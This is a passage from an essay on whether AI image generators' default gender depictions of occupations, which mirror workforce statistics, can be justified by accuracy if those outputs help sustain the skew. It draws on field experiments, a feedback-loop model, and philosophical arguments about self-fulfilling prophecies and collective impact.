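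The main limitation is that everyone in the main experiment had already registered an interest in social work. A man who had been convinced by years of seeing female social workers that the job was not for him would probably never have registered. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the last step towards an occupation than about the earlier ones, when a child rules it out. The results may also not apply to women entering mostly male jobs, such as engineering.

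### Scientists in French classrooms

A trial in French high schools reached people at an earlier stage. In *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), Breda, Grenet and colleagues (2023) evaluated classroom visits by women who work in science. The L'Oréal Foundation, the cosmetics company's charity, ran the program and helped fund the study.

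The trial involved 19,451 students in 98 schools in the Paris region during the 2015–16 school year. In each school, a randomly chosen half of the participating classes received a one-hour visit from one of 56 women. Of these women, 35 worked for L'Oréal and 21 were young researchers. They presented facts about scientific careers, showed two short videos that challenged stereotypes, and talked with the class about their own work, pay and family life.

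Students in grade 10 were no more likely to choose the science track the following year. Among girls in grade 12 who were already on that track, the visits raised enrollment in selective STEM programs by 3.1 percentage points, from 11.0%, and in male-dominated fields, such as physics and computer science, by 3.4 points, from 16.6%. These two groups of programs overlap heavily. The girls' enrollment in STEM as a whole rose by only 2 points, which could be chance, so some may have moved from biology and earth science into fields with fewer women.

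The changes occurred mainly among girls who were good at mathematics. Boys' enrollment changed little, but the trial could not establish that boys and girls responded differently.

Girls were about half of the grade 12 students. At the enrollment rates in the unvisited classes, they would make up about 30% of students entering male-dominated STEM programs. The estimated effects of the visits on both girls and boys would raise that share to about 34%. This is a large change for a one-hour visit, but it is a change in first-year university enrollment, and some of these students may leave the field before they enter the workforce.

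The visits also provide evidence on whether knowing that a workforce is skewed discourages people. Students in the visited classes were 12 to 17 percentage points more likely to know that men outnumber women in science-related jobs. They were also 4 to 10 points more likely to agree that women do not really like science, and 7 to 15 points more likely to say that women face discrimination there. Breda and colleagues suggest that students were trying to explain the imbalance they had just learned about, which is a plausible way for a correct statistic to strengthen a stereotype.

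Yet more grade 12 girls chose male-dominated fields. The rest of the visit improved students' opinion of scientific careers, and knowing about the imbalance did not cancel its effect. The most effective visitors made these careers attractive without dwelling on how few women have them. The finding about visitors is weaker than the main result, because they chose which schools to visit and differed in many ways. The trial also did not test the statistic on its own, so it cannot show whether hearing only that most engineers are men would lower girls' enrollment.

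### An hour, an email and a passing glance

A class visit, a recruitment photograph and a default AI picture differ in much more than the gender of the person shown. The French students, many of whom were about to choose a degree, spent an hour with someone who could answer their questions. They learned what scientists earn and how they combine work with a family. If the visits worked because of this information, a picture of a woman in a laboratory would have little effect, because it contains almost none of it.

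Role models may not need to appear in person to have an effect. Breda and colleagues cite an experiment by Del Carpio and Guadalupe (2021) in which a virtual role model led more women to apply for a software-coding program. But a virtual role model is still a particular person with a career that viewers can imagine following, unlike the invented engineer in an AI-generated picture.

Delfino's photograph gave candidates much less exposure than a class visit would, and they may have looked at it for only a few seconds. But it showed a real employee, came from the employer, and arrived just when they had to decide whether to apply. Someone who notices a generated picture of an engineer at the top of a web page usually has no such decision to make and no reason to think about the engineer's gender.

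An even smaller intervention is to change only the wording of a job title. German job titles have masculine and feminine forms, and speakers have traditionally used the masculine plural *Ingenieure* for engineers in general. *Changing (S)expectations* (Vervecken, Hannover and Wolter, 2013) compared such titles with paired forms such as *Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieure*, which name women and men. Primary-school girls expressed more interest in typically male jobs when they heard the paired forms. A language model writing in German has to choose between such forms, so the titles in the study are close to real default outputs. But the children only reported their interest, years before they could act on it, and the male visitors to Delfino's recruitment website show that interest need not lead to an application.

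Each default picture has a weak influence, but people could see many of them. The effects might add up, or people might stop noticing the pictures, and neither field experiment tested repeated exposure. Many of the pictures would also repeat what children already see in films, schoolbooks and their parents' workplaces, so each new one might change very little.

### Can anyone estimate the influence of AI outputs?

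To estimate *k*, the weight of AI outputs in the feedback loop model, researchers would need two otherwise similar groups that see different shares of women in AI outputs. They could then calculate:

*k* = difference in women's share of entrants / difference in women's share of the outputs

Delfino's experiment comes closest to this comparison, although it used ordinary photographs and measured applications. Men made up 17% of applicants who had seen a photograph of a woman and 18% of those who had seen one of a man. If replacing the woman with a man counts as a change from 0% to 100% men in the pictures, the weight is 1/100, or 0.01. Given her standard errors, it could be anywhere from roughly −0.01 to 0.03. The small rise in men's share came from fewer women applying, as men's applications did not increase.

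The figure of 0.01 is right only if the candidates had never seen another picture of a social worker, so it would be a mistake to put it into the model. Suppose each of them had already seen 99 others, and that every picture counts equally. Replacing one woman with a man then changes men's share of all the pictures by one percentage point. If men's share of applicants also rises by one point, the weight is 1. The same result therefore fits either almost no influence or complete influence, depending on how earlier pictures count, which cannot be determined from the experiment. The measured difference could also easily be chance, so the result is compatible with no influence at all.

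The French trial does not yield a value for *k* either, because a class visit changes many things at once and can't sensibly be converted into a share of women in pictures. But the trial makes a value of exactly 1 hard to believe, since at that value an hour with a scientist could make no difference.

These experiments therefore rule out very little. Critics cannot cite values such as 0.2 or 0.5 as measured effects, and Delfino's result for men does not give defenders proof that the true value is zero.

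A better test would randomly assign schools to image generators with different defaults, keep those assignments for several years, and record which students go on to study engineering. Students in one group of schools might see 11.2% women among the pictured engineers, to match American mechanical engineers, and students in the other might see 50%. Suppose women make up 20% of those who enter engineering from the first group. If *k* were 0.2, their share in the second group would be 7.8 points higher, and researchers would need about 470 entrants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If *k* were 0.01, the difference would be 0.4 points, and they would need about 170,000 entrants from each group. Both samples would have to be larger than this because students at the same school tend to be alike. A trial of realistic size could therefore detect a large influence but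 would probably miss a small one.

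## If an output helps cause a statistic, does its accuracy still justify it?

The evidence doesn't show whether AI outputs hold down women's share of engineers a little. If they do, a generator that mirrors the workforce would still be accurate, but critics say its accuracy would no longer be enough to justify its outputs.

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a reason. A woman sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. If the owner tells her that the wall is white, she has a reason to think her conclusion is false, which Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If she instead learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall, she has an undercutting defeater. White and red walls would both look red under that lamp, so she has lost her reason for thinking the wall is red without gaining a reason to think it is some other color.

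If the critics' argument works, a developer can no longer use accuracy to justify mirroring occupational statistics. Mirroring might still be right for other reasons, so anyone who wants to show that it is wrong needs a further argument.

### The argument in steps

1. The accuracy defense justifies default outputs by the fact that they match the occupational statistic.
2. The outputs help to produce that statistic.
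3. If doing something helps to produce a fact, that fact alone does not justify doing it.
4. Therefore, the match with the statistic does not by itself justify the outputs.

A defender can object to step 1 that a statistic's truth does not depend on what caused it. The sentence "89% of American mechanical engineers are men" is true even if all of those men chose engineering because of a picture. A user who asks for the figure wants a true answer, and its causes give the developer no reason to tell her anything else.

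This reply succeeds for questions of fact. It is weaker for a prompt like "draw an engineer", which leaves gender open, so the developer has to choose a default and offers accuracy as the reason. Critics can object to that choice while accepting that every statement about the workforce remains true. A defender can still say that users want realistic pictures, but the accuracy defense doesn't cover outputs that cause harm, so this answer also depends on whether those pictures cause harm.

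Step 2 remains unproven, and the argument does not apply if AI outputs have no influence on who enters a job. Critics need some evidence of that influence, since its mere possibility does not defeat the accuracy defense, just as the mere possibility of a red lamp does not stop anyone from trusting their eyes. Experiments in which generated pictures shifted people's estimates of who does a job, or a biased assistant changed the career advice that students wrote, provide weak evidence. The defender is not in a much better position, because the claim that AI outputs do not cause the skew is also unproven.

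Step 3 is too strong. A dictionary records how people spell a word, and people then look the word up and spell it that way. The entry helps preserve the spelling it reports, but its accuracy still justifies it. By contrast, if a low credit score makes a loan more expensive and the borrower misses payments as a result, the lender cannot justify the score by pointing to the missed payments.

The two cases differ because a borrower has good reason to complain about being pushed into debt, while nobody has reason to complain about a settled spelling. Critics should therefore limit step 3 to facts that someone can reasonably object to. But then they can no longer stay neutral about whether the occupational skew is a problem. Pictures that help to preserve the skew resemble the dictionary if men and women would choose different jobs even under fair conditions, but they resemble the credit score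 if many women avoid engineering because others have discouraged them.

Philosophers and statisticians have offered several ideas that could support the limited version of step 3.

### Process mistakes and missing error signals

King and Mertens say that people make a *process mistake* when they treat something as independent of their activity even though their activity influences it. A lender makes one by treating "credit risk" as a fixed trait of the borrower. If AI outputs influence who becomes an engineer, a developer makes the same mistake by saying that society alone causes the skew in the profession.

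Process mistakes make it hard to hold anyone responsible. The predictor can say she was only predicting the outcome, and the person who acted on her prediction can say he expected it anyway. Similarly, a developer could say that it only copied the workforce, and a publisher that it only used the picture available.

A self-fulfilling prediction can also hide other mistakes. King and Mertens imagine two police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Neither knows that a software bug has made the predictions almost random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted areas. They record more offenses there, so the predictions seem correct and her confidence in them grows. King and Mertens call mistakes like hers errors without error signals. Captain Rotation changes which officers go to the predicted areas but not how many. She finds no match between the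 predictions and the recorded crime, so she learns that something is wrong.

This problem affects default pictures less than crime maps, because recorded crime can change within a month while a workforce changes slowly. Take the invented job from the feedback loop model, in which women are 20% of workers and would be 40% of new entrants without AI influence. Suppose a faulty generator shows only 10% women and its pictures have a weight of 0.2. With 5% of workers replaced each year, women's share after a year would be 20.7%, about twice the share in the pictures. Anyone who compared the pictures with a labor survey would notice the fault, but they could not tell from the comparison that women's share would have reached 21% without the pictures.

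The best reply is that a developer can correct a process mistake without changing any pictures. It can admit that its outputs may influence the workforce and continue to mirror occupational statistics. King and Mertens themselves describe a self-fulfilling prophecy that involves no process mistake. In their example, tests on a patient in a coma predict a poor outcome, so the doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies. The doctors understand that acting on the prediction will make it come true, and their decision may be right.

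The reply shows that bad reasoning about a policy does not make the policy bad, but the coma case does not support the accuracy defense. The doctors justify their decision by the patient's interests. They cannot cite the death as proof that the test was reliable, because the patient would have died after the withdrawal whether the test was right or wrong. Likewise, a developer who admits that its outputs influence the statistic has to defend mirroring on some ground other than the claim that the outputs merely record what society does.

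### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes

A medical example shows that using an accurate model can harm patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the hospital stops treating them with radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would have helped most.

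The paper's example has no survival figures, so the ones below are invented. There are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumors. The last column shows the AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

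| Who receives radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumors | Survivors, fast-growing tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumors | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumors | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| No one | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

For a model that sorts patients into only two groups, van Amsterdam and colleagues give a simple formula. The AUC is the average of two shares, which in this case are the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors and the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones:

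- Everyone treated: ½ × (70/120 + 50/80) = 0.60
- Only slow-growing tumors treated: ½ × (70/100 + 70/100) = 0.70

The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the model's AUC improves because the two groups now differ more. Conversely, if the hospital had treated no one and then began treating patients with fast-growing tumors, it would save 20 lives, but the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. A manager who looked only at the AUC might then abandon a policy that was saving patients.

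Checking the model's calibration would have revealed the change. A model is *calibrated* if its predicted percentages come true, so that half of the patients with a predicted survival chance of 50% survive. The hospital's model gave patients with fast-growing tumors a 50% chance, but after the new policy only 30% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if nobody's treatment changed, or if it changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect.

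However, that warning disappears if the hospital updates the model with the new records. The model then predicts 30% survival for fast-growing tumors, the hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy, and 30% survive. The predictions are accurate every year, but 20 of every 100 such patients die when radiotherapy could have saved them. A developer that adjusts its pictures to match each new labor survey gets no warning either.

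Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers. Measuring the model's accuracy more carefully would not show whether it helps.

A defender can reply that the predictions were true and that the decision to withhold treatment killed the patients. Someone who asked how long people with fast-growing tumors survive at this hospital should have been told 30%. Showing a picture of an engineer withholds nothing from anyone, so it is much less likely to cause harm. But choosing a default for millions of users is also a decision, and the hospital example shows that accuracy cannot settle whether a decision is good.

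The comparison is also limited because people disagree about whether an engineering workforce with more women would be better, and by how much, whereas everyone agrees that 50 survivors are better than 30. The medical example supports the claim that accuracy is not enough to justify an output, but it does not show that mirroring does harm.

### The kidnapper's argument

Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, shows how an argument can be sound and still fail to justify the person who gives it. He imagines a kidnapper who says this to a child's parents:

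- Children should be with their parents.
- I will not return your child unless you pay me.
- So you should pay me.

A friend could give the parents the same argument without doing anything wrong. The premises are true and, leaving aside worries such as encouraging other kidnappers, the conclusion follows. But the argument does not justify the kidnapper, because he himself makes the second premise true.

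Cohen discussed the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Supporters of such cuts argued that talented people would work harder if they kept more of their pay and that the poor would benefit. Cohen did not dispute this prediction. He asked how the argument would sound if a talented rich person gave it to a poor one. The rich person would have to explain why he would work less if the rate went back up to 60%, since his own choice helps make the prediction true. In Cohen's view, anyone who "makes, or helps to make" a premise true has to be ready to justify the fact that it is true.

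A developer's argument has the same form. Default pictures should match the workforce, and few engineers are women, so the developer's pictures of engineers should show few women. A labor economist who had no part in making the pictures can make this argument without explaining their own conduct. If the pictures help keep women out of engineering, the developer also has to explain its part in making the second premise true.

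Developers can reply that they differ from the kidnapper, who acts deliberately and could release the child today. They do not intend to keep women out of engineering, and no single developer could bring the field to parity by changing the pictures its model produces. These differences greatly reduce any blame, but the developer may still have something to explain, because Cohen's principle also covers people who merely help to make a premise true.

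A better reply is that a demand for justification may have a good answer. *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) defends high pay against Cohen by separating pay that talented people demand from pay that others offer them. It argues that such offers can fit the ideal of a society that cooperates for everyone's benefit. If so, a talented person may be able to justify accepting a high salary. A developer might also have a good answer, for example that users want realistic pictures and that the pictures' influence is trivial.

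The parents should probably still pay, as the kidnapper's argument concludes, and only the kidnapper loses the right to rely on that argument. This restriction is narrower than Pollock's undercutting, which would take the reason away from everyone who knows about the red lamp. Cohen's principle therefore shows only that a developer who helps cause the skew cannot defend itself by citing the skew and leaving out its own part. Accuracy may still count in favor of mirrored pictures.

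The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point about statistical discrimination, or treating people according to statistics about their group. Such statistics often result partly from how people have chosen to treat the group, and those people cannot regard the figures as outside their control. Suppose a company trains its male technicians better than its female ones and finds that the women make more mistakes. The figures may be correct, but they do not justify promoting only men, because the company could have produced different figures by training everyone equally.

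This example is closer to the developer's situation, since the company makes no threats and may not have noticed what it was doing. But the company produced nearly all of the difference it cites, whereas schools, employers, families and the media all help produce the gender split in engineering. A developer can therefore fairly object if critics blame AI for the whole skew. The developer is still responsible for its own contribution, though how much a small contribution matters is a separate question.

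### True figures and false lessons

An accurate statement can also mislead by making a pattern look permanent. The philosopher Sally Haslanger, drawing on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, considers a society in which powerful men expect women to be submissive and treat them in ways that make many of them so. Someone there who says "women are submissive" describes a real pattern, but the sentence also suggests that women are submissive by nature. That explanation is false and hides the treatment that produced the pattern, yet it is easier to believe because the observation is true.

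Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, finds a related fault in beliefs about statistics. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, which concerns when people can legitimately extend it to unobserved cases. People who believe a statistic also have some idea, usually unspoken, of when it would hold. If that idea is wrong, they can draw false conclusions from a correct number. Munton argues that this can happen with any statistic, whether or not its subject is sensitive.

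Suppose a café is wrongly listed online as closed on Mondays and has only ten customers on a typical Monday. That number is correct, but if the owner concludes from it that few people in the neighborhood want coffee on Mondays, she is assuming that few would come even if they knew the café was open. If she then closes on Mondays, the listing becomes true.

A student can make the same kind of mistake with the gender split in engineering. In the United States, 11.2% of mechanical engineers are women, but she cannot infer from this how well she would do in the job or what the profession will look like in twenty years. In the French classroom trial, students who learned about the imbalance believed more strongly that women do not really like science, though other parts of the visits may have caused this.

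Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, goes further and asks whether people can ever have good reasons to neglect a base rate for the sake of knowledge. She argues that fitting beliefs closely to the evidence may help people know the actual world but make it harder for them to learn how things could be different, and that this tension can make it rational to neglect some demographic base rates. Her talk on the same question, *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, discusses rules about gender stereotypes and the representation of minorities in children's books. A child whose books show as few female engineers as the workforce does may know fairly well who does the job today and still have a poor idea of who could do it.

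The natural reply is that a misleading statistic needs an explanation, not a different number. "In 2025, 11.2% of mechanical engineers in the United States were women" gives a date and a place, and it does not suggest that women are unsuited to the job. A chatbot could add that the figure has changed over time or differs between countries. This works well for text about the workforce but less well for a default picture, which usually comes without a date or explanation, although such a picture may not make any general claim that needs correcting. A diversified default can also mislead if people who see equal numbers of men and women conclude that the imbalance has disappeared.

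Haslanger's and Munton's points do not depend on AI causing anything, because a pattern that came entirely from schools and employers could look just as permanent. Their work therefore gives critics a reason to worry about mirroring even if step 2 is false. But it gives less support to step 3, which is about people who help produce the facts they cite.

### Would the statistic have been the same anyway?

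These arguments also differ in how much influence AI outputs must have. Some require transformative influence, meaning that the outputs changed the outcome, while others require only operative influence.

| Argument | Influence it needs |
|---|---|
| Process mistakes and missing error signals | Operative |
| The harmful medical model | Transformative |
| Cohen and Lippert-Rasmussen | Operative |
| Haslanger and Munton | None, unless the mistaken belief is about the influence of AI itself |

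If a developer's outputs help cause the skew, a developer who treats the skew as independent of them is mistaken about how it arises, even if schools would have produced the same skew anyway. The outputs' influence is also enough to hide errors in the prediction, because the outcome will match the prediction whether or not schools alone would have produced it.

The medical model harms patients only if they would otherwise have lived. If patients with fast-growing tumors had died just as often with radiotherapy as without it, withholding it would have caused no deaths and spared them the side effects. Similarly, the argument that the pictures harm women by keeping them out of engineering requires that at least some women would have entered the field if the pictures had been different.

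Cohen's principle applies even if a second kidnapper would have taken the child had the first not done so. The first still cannot justify his demand by saying that the parents will not get their child back without paying. But kidnapping is wrong in itself, unlike drawing a male engineer. If a developer could show that its pictures changed nothing for anyone, that would probably be a satisfactory justification. Helping to cause the statistic is therefore enough to raise the question of whether the developer's pictures are justified, but may not be enough to make that question difficult to answer.

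Haslanger's and Munton's arguments require only that the pattern could change. The kind of influence AI has matters only for the belief that women's share would be the same whatever AI systems showed. That belief is mistaken if the influence is transformative, but not if it is merely operative, because women's share would then be the same without the pictures.

King and Mertens say that it is often easier to see that a prediction brought about its outcome, which is an operative influence, than to say what would have happened otherwise. With a police patrol, for example, an observer can follow each step from the prediction to the arrests. Default pictures are probably different, because nobody can trace one woman's choice of career back through the thousands of pictures she has seen. Researchers would have to compare groups that saw different pictures, and such a comparison detects an influence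 only if it changes the result. In practice, then, critics need evidence of a transformative influence even for arguments that in theory require only an operative one.

Besides undercutting the accuracy defense, the same evidence would help critics argue that mirroring is wrong because of its effects. They would also have to show that it keeps some people out of jobs they would otherwise have entered, that this harms those people or treats them unjustly, and that the developer could reasonably avoid it.

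## Does a small influence matter, and may developers steer with it?

Even if AI outputs keep some women out of engineering, a developer can argue that its own contribution is too small to matter, that official statistics influence people in the same way, or that a generator showing equal numbers of men and women would also steer people.

### Small contributions to a large effect

A girl who sees a generated picture of a male engineer has probably seen many other male engineers on television, in stock photographs and in search results. If the picture had shown a woman, the girl's idea of the profession might be almost the same. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls this kind of difficulty the problem of collective impact. It arises when enough people acting differently would prevent serious harm, but no single act seems to make a difference.

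In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a factory whose tall smokestack scatters poison so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from it. One molecule harms nobody, but thousands of factories do the same and together make people ill. Each owner can apparently say that running a cleaner factory would have helped no one.

Kagan thinks many such cases contain a hidden threshold. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 triggers an order, and the farm raises and kills 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know her place in the sequence should expect to add 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, as if the butcher ordered one bird for each one he sold.

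Career choices have thresholds too, because a girl either applies for an engineering degree or doesn't. One more picture will leave almost every decision unchanged, but it might sway a girl who is undecided. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system's default pictures lower the chance of choosing engineering by one in ten thousand for each of two million girls. None of them could notice the effect, but on average 200 fewer would choose engineering.

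Such averages can mislead if something offsets the change. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, reports the objection that, depending on how the supply chain works, one purchase may have so little chance of affecting production that the buyer's enjoyment outweighs the expected harm. Similarly, if an engineering program loses a female applicant but would admit another woman in her place, the loss does not change the workforce's gender balance.

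Some influences, such as a slight loss of confidence that changes no decision, may never reach a threshold. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a relevant case, which McMahan (2021) examines in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*. A thousand torturers each press a button that gives the same thousand victims an electric shock too weak to feel. Together, the shocks cause eight hours of agony. Parfit offered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Either tiny increases in the pain of a thousand people add up to a large total, or each torturer is responsible as part of a group that causes great suffering.

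In another version, a single torturer presses his button when natural causes are about to give the victims almost as much pain. McMahan considers this just as wrong as joining 999 other torturers, and more wrong than giving a barely noticeable shock to a thousand people who are in no other pain. Those shocks inflict the same total pain, but they don't add to anyone's agony.

On this view, if television and stock photographs already discourage girls from engineering, that does not excuse an image generator, because one more discouraging picture adds to a larger harm. However, McMahan's torturers knowingly and intentionally add to the pain, and in his example a thousand small pains do amount to agony. Each new picture, by contrast, may have less effect on someone who has already seen hundreds, and if that effect shrinks to nothing, the generator adds nothing to the harm.

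In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew his earlier claim that it is a mistake to ignore the effects of what people together do. In his consequentialist account, people should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, which is the sum of each possible good or bad effect multiplied by its chance. What others do is part of the circumstances. On this account, a developer would count television among those circumstances and ask what its own choice would probably change.

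Nefsky doubts that expected effects always give people a strong enough reason to act. On her own account, as Asker summarizes it, an act can help bring about an outcome without deciding whether it happens. The outcome must still be open, and the number of people who act must be able to affect it. In Asker's example, passengers are bailing out a sinking ship, but their efforts are superfluous if automatic pumps are certain to save it anyway. Changing the pictures would likewise be superfluous if schools and employers had already settled who becomes an engineer. Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by her own standards, partly because it doesn't provide a strong enough reason to act in all the cases it should cover.

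Nefsky also argues that the value of expressing concern cannot by itself solve the problem. Someone who wants to show concern for thirsty people could hold up a banner instead of giving them water. A developer could likewise publish a statement in support of women in engineering and leave its pictures unchanged.

### A few systems with very many users

Most of these examples involve many people who each do one small thing. A teacher who chooses one picture for a poster is like Kagan's customer, but a developer is like a supermarket chain that decides how many chickens all its stores will order. One decision about defaults affects every picture for which users don't specify gender, so the developer has to consider the effect of the whole policy.

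In the feedback loop model, suppose 10,000 people enter mechanical engineering each year and *k*, the weight of AI outputs in determining who enters, is only 0.01. Raising women's share of all AI outputs from 11.2% to 50% would then raise their share of entrants by about 0.39 percentage points, or 39 women a year. If one developer's system accounted for a quarter of that influence, that developer's decision would add about ten women a year. There would also be about ten fewer men, because the model holds the number of entrants constant. That is a small effect on the profession, but a large one for a single decision about pictures. Unlike with poison or torture, whether this change is an improvement depends on why women were rare in the first place.

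Relying on only a few systems also makes errors more uniform. Thousands of photographers and editors make different choices, and some of their biases may cancel out. A single model can repeat the same bias for all its users, and different models can share a bias. For example, van der Linden and colleagues found mostly female chefs in all four language models.

A few companies can coordinate more easily than millions of drivers or shoppers. Kahn argues in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that individuals have duties to help create institutions that reliably, fairly and efficiently prevent harms resulting from many uncoordinated actions. If companies have a similar duty, a developer with a small market share could meet it by supporting common rules for testing default outputs, even if changing its own pictures would achieve little.

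### Official statistics and news reports

The BLS publishes figures showing that few mechanical engineers are women, and a girl who reads them might lose interest in the job. King and Mertens note that publishing a prediction can start a self-fulfilling prophecy, and publishing a statistic could have a similar effect. If every output that helps preserve a skew were morally wrong, critics would have to condemn labor statistics and the news reports that quote them.

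Critics can reply that the pictures a system produces by default usually lack the date, causes and limits that can accompany a statistic. A system can draw a man in a hard hat thousands of times without explaining the pattern it repeats.

This difference depends partly on how people use the material. A headline may leave out the date, readers may skip the notes, and a teacher can print a caption under a picture. Explanations don't always prevent stereotyping, since belief in one stereotype became more common after the French classroom visits.

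More importantly, if the BLS stopped publishing its figures, people could no longer show that women are rare in a job, check whether a policy had changed this, or notice that an image generator exaggerates the skew. A user who needs a picture for an article about bridges loses no such knowledge if the picture shows a female engineer. The developer also has a choice that the BLS lacks, because a picture of a man or a woman can satisfy a request for "an engineer", while someone who asks for women's share of an occupation in 2025 wants the measured figure.

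Critics can therefore defend publishing the statistics while objecting to mirroring them in pictures. But they cannot claim that influencing people is always wrong. They should also apply their argument to the photograph above a news story about engineers, since the editor who picks it has much the same freedom as a developer.

### No neutral default

Any share of women in the pictures can influence people, including one half. A developer could avoid the choice by asking the user to specify a gender or by drawing a figure without one, but many users simply want a picture of a person. Take again the invented job from the feedback loop model, in which women are 20% of workers and would be 40% of new entrants without AI. If *k* is 0.2, the pictures have these effects:

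| Women in the pictures | Women among entrants | Change due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32% | −8 points |
| 20%, as in the workforce | 36% | −4 points |
| 40% | 40% | none |
| 50%, parity | 42% | +2 points |
| 100% | 52% | +12 points |

Only pictures showing 40% women leave the share of women among entrants unchanged. That figure matches neither the current workforce nor parity, and nobody can observe it directly once AI outputs influence who enters. A developer could approach it by matching the pictures to each year's entrants instead of the whole workforce. If the pictures first showed 20% women, 36% of entrants would be women. Showing 36% the next year would raise the entrants' share to 39.2%, and showing 39.2% after that would raise it to 39.8%.

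In the model, ceasing to reinforce a skew is also distinct from pushing against it. Changing the pictures from 20% to 40% women ends AI's contribution to the skew. Raising the figure to 50% makes women's share of entrants two percentage points higher than it would be without AI. For a job in which women are 11.2% of both the workforce and the uninfluenced entrants, pictures that mirror the workforce have no effect. Showing equal numbers of women and men would raise women's share of entrants to about 19%, and all of that increase would come from pushing against the skew.

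Developers need less justification to stop reinforcing a skew than to push against it, because stopping only removes their own influence. To push against it, they need a reason to change what would happen without them, such as correcting an injustice that others caused. But stopping is neutral only in the sense that AI no longer adds to the skew. The effects of parents, schools and employers remain, whether or not they are fair.

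### The right to steer

Steering people's choices raises a worry about autonomy, their ability to direct their own lives. A student might choose engineering partly because a company changed its pictures to influence her without her knowledge. King and Mertens argue that people who deliberately bring about a self-fulfilling prophecy depend on others not understanding what is happening. If everyone knows that a "prediction" is only a means of producing its outcome, it no longer works as a prediction.

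Their argument applies to a parity default that works by making people believe that half of engineers are already women. The developer would be relying on a false belief. But a picture can also work by showing a girl that women can do the job. That is true, and she could still accept it if she knew why the developer had chosen the picture. Developers therefore have a better case for pictures that would still work if viewers knew their purpose.

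People may also object that nobody elected the developers. Voters can remove legislators who support a target for women in engineering, but they have no such control over a company. Richter and colleagues see a problem when large technology companies make these decisions alone. They warn that ignoring users' expectations or trying to educate users could provoke a backlash and deepen social divisions, though their experiment did not test this.

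These concerns apply to mirroring as well. If pictures influence careers, a company that mirrors the workforce also influences careers without a mandate, and viewers are no more aware of it. Users may prefer realistic pictures, but their preference isn't consent from a pupil who sees the pictures on a classroom wall. The objection is to a few companies having so much influence, so it doesn't favor matching occupational statistics over other targets.

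A developer could provide the openness that Richter and colleagues recommend by publishing the target share for each occupation, its source and the reason for choosing it. Developers who mirror the workforce also choose a target, so the same requirement should cover them. They could then no longer say that they merely copied the workforce, and outsiders could test whether the outputs matched the stated policy.

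Disclosure would do less to protect autonomy. The pupil who sees the picture on the wall will not read the developer's policy, and knowing about an influence may not remove it. In the experiments described earlier, telling people that AI had made the pictures or making them aware of stereotypes had limited effects at most. Explaining why a developer chose its target might work better, but those experiments did not test this.

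### Discrimination or preference?

Whether a push is justified depends largely on why men and women hold different jobs, a pattern researchers call occupational segregation. One explanation is discrimination, in which employers turn people away because of their gender, colleagues make them unwelcome, or teachers discourage them from trying. The other is preference, in which men and women on average choose different jobs because they want different kinds of work.

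The hiring experiments described earlier give some support to the discrimination explanation. They suggest employers may help keep men out of nursing and, in some places, women out of engineering. But they measure only responses to job applications, not harassment or blocked promotions.

Much of the gender gap in engineering arises before employers are involved, because far fewer women than men plan to study it. This fits the preference explanation, but it doesn't show where the preferences came from. A girl who has accepted the common childhood belief that boys are better at engineering may sincerely prefer another career, even if nobody ever turned her away.

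The French classroom visits and Delfino's emails changed some of these choices, so preferences depend partly on what people know and whom they have met. But even after a visit, about four in five of the girls in final-year science classes did not enter male-dominated fields. And a choice that changes with new information was not necessarily the result of injustice.

The evidence doesn't show how much of the skew in any occupation comes from unfair barriers and how much from choices men and women would make under fair conditions, and the split may differ between nursing and engineering. If unfair barriers keep women out of engineering, outputs that mirror the skew may help preserve an injustice, so developers have a reason to stop reinforcing it and perhaps to push against it. If men and women would make different choices under fair conditions, the skew wrongs nobody, and pushing against it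 may lead some people into work that suits them less.

In his draft, Parfit describes a choice under similar uncertainty. Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts, with equal odds of either. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is never the best choice in hindsight, but closing either of the others saves only five on average.

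A moderately diversified default could serve as the third gate. If women would be 11.2% of entrants to mechanical engineering without AI and *k* is 0.2, as before, pictures showing 20% women would raise their share by 1.8 points, compared with 7.8 under parity. The moderate default would help a little if the skew is unjust, and would steer fewer people than parity would if it is not. It is the better choice only if it avoids most of the harm in both cases, as the third gate does. If helping too little would do much more harm than steering people without good reason, parity could be the better choice even for a developer who thinks the skew is probably fair.

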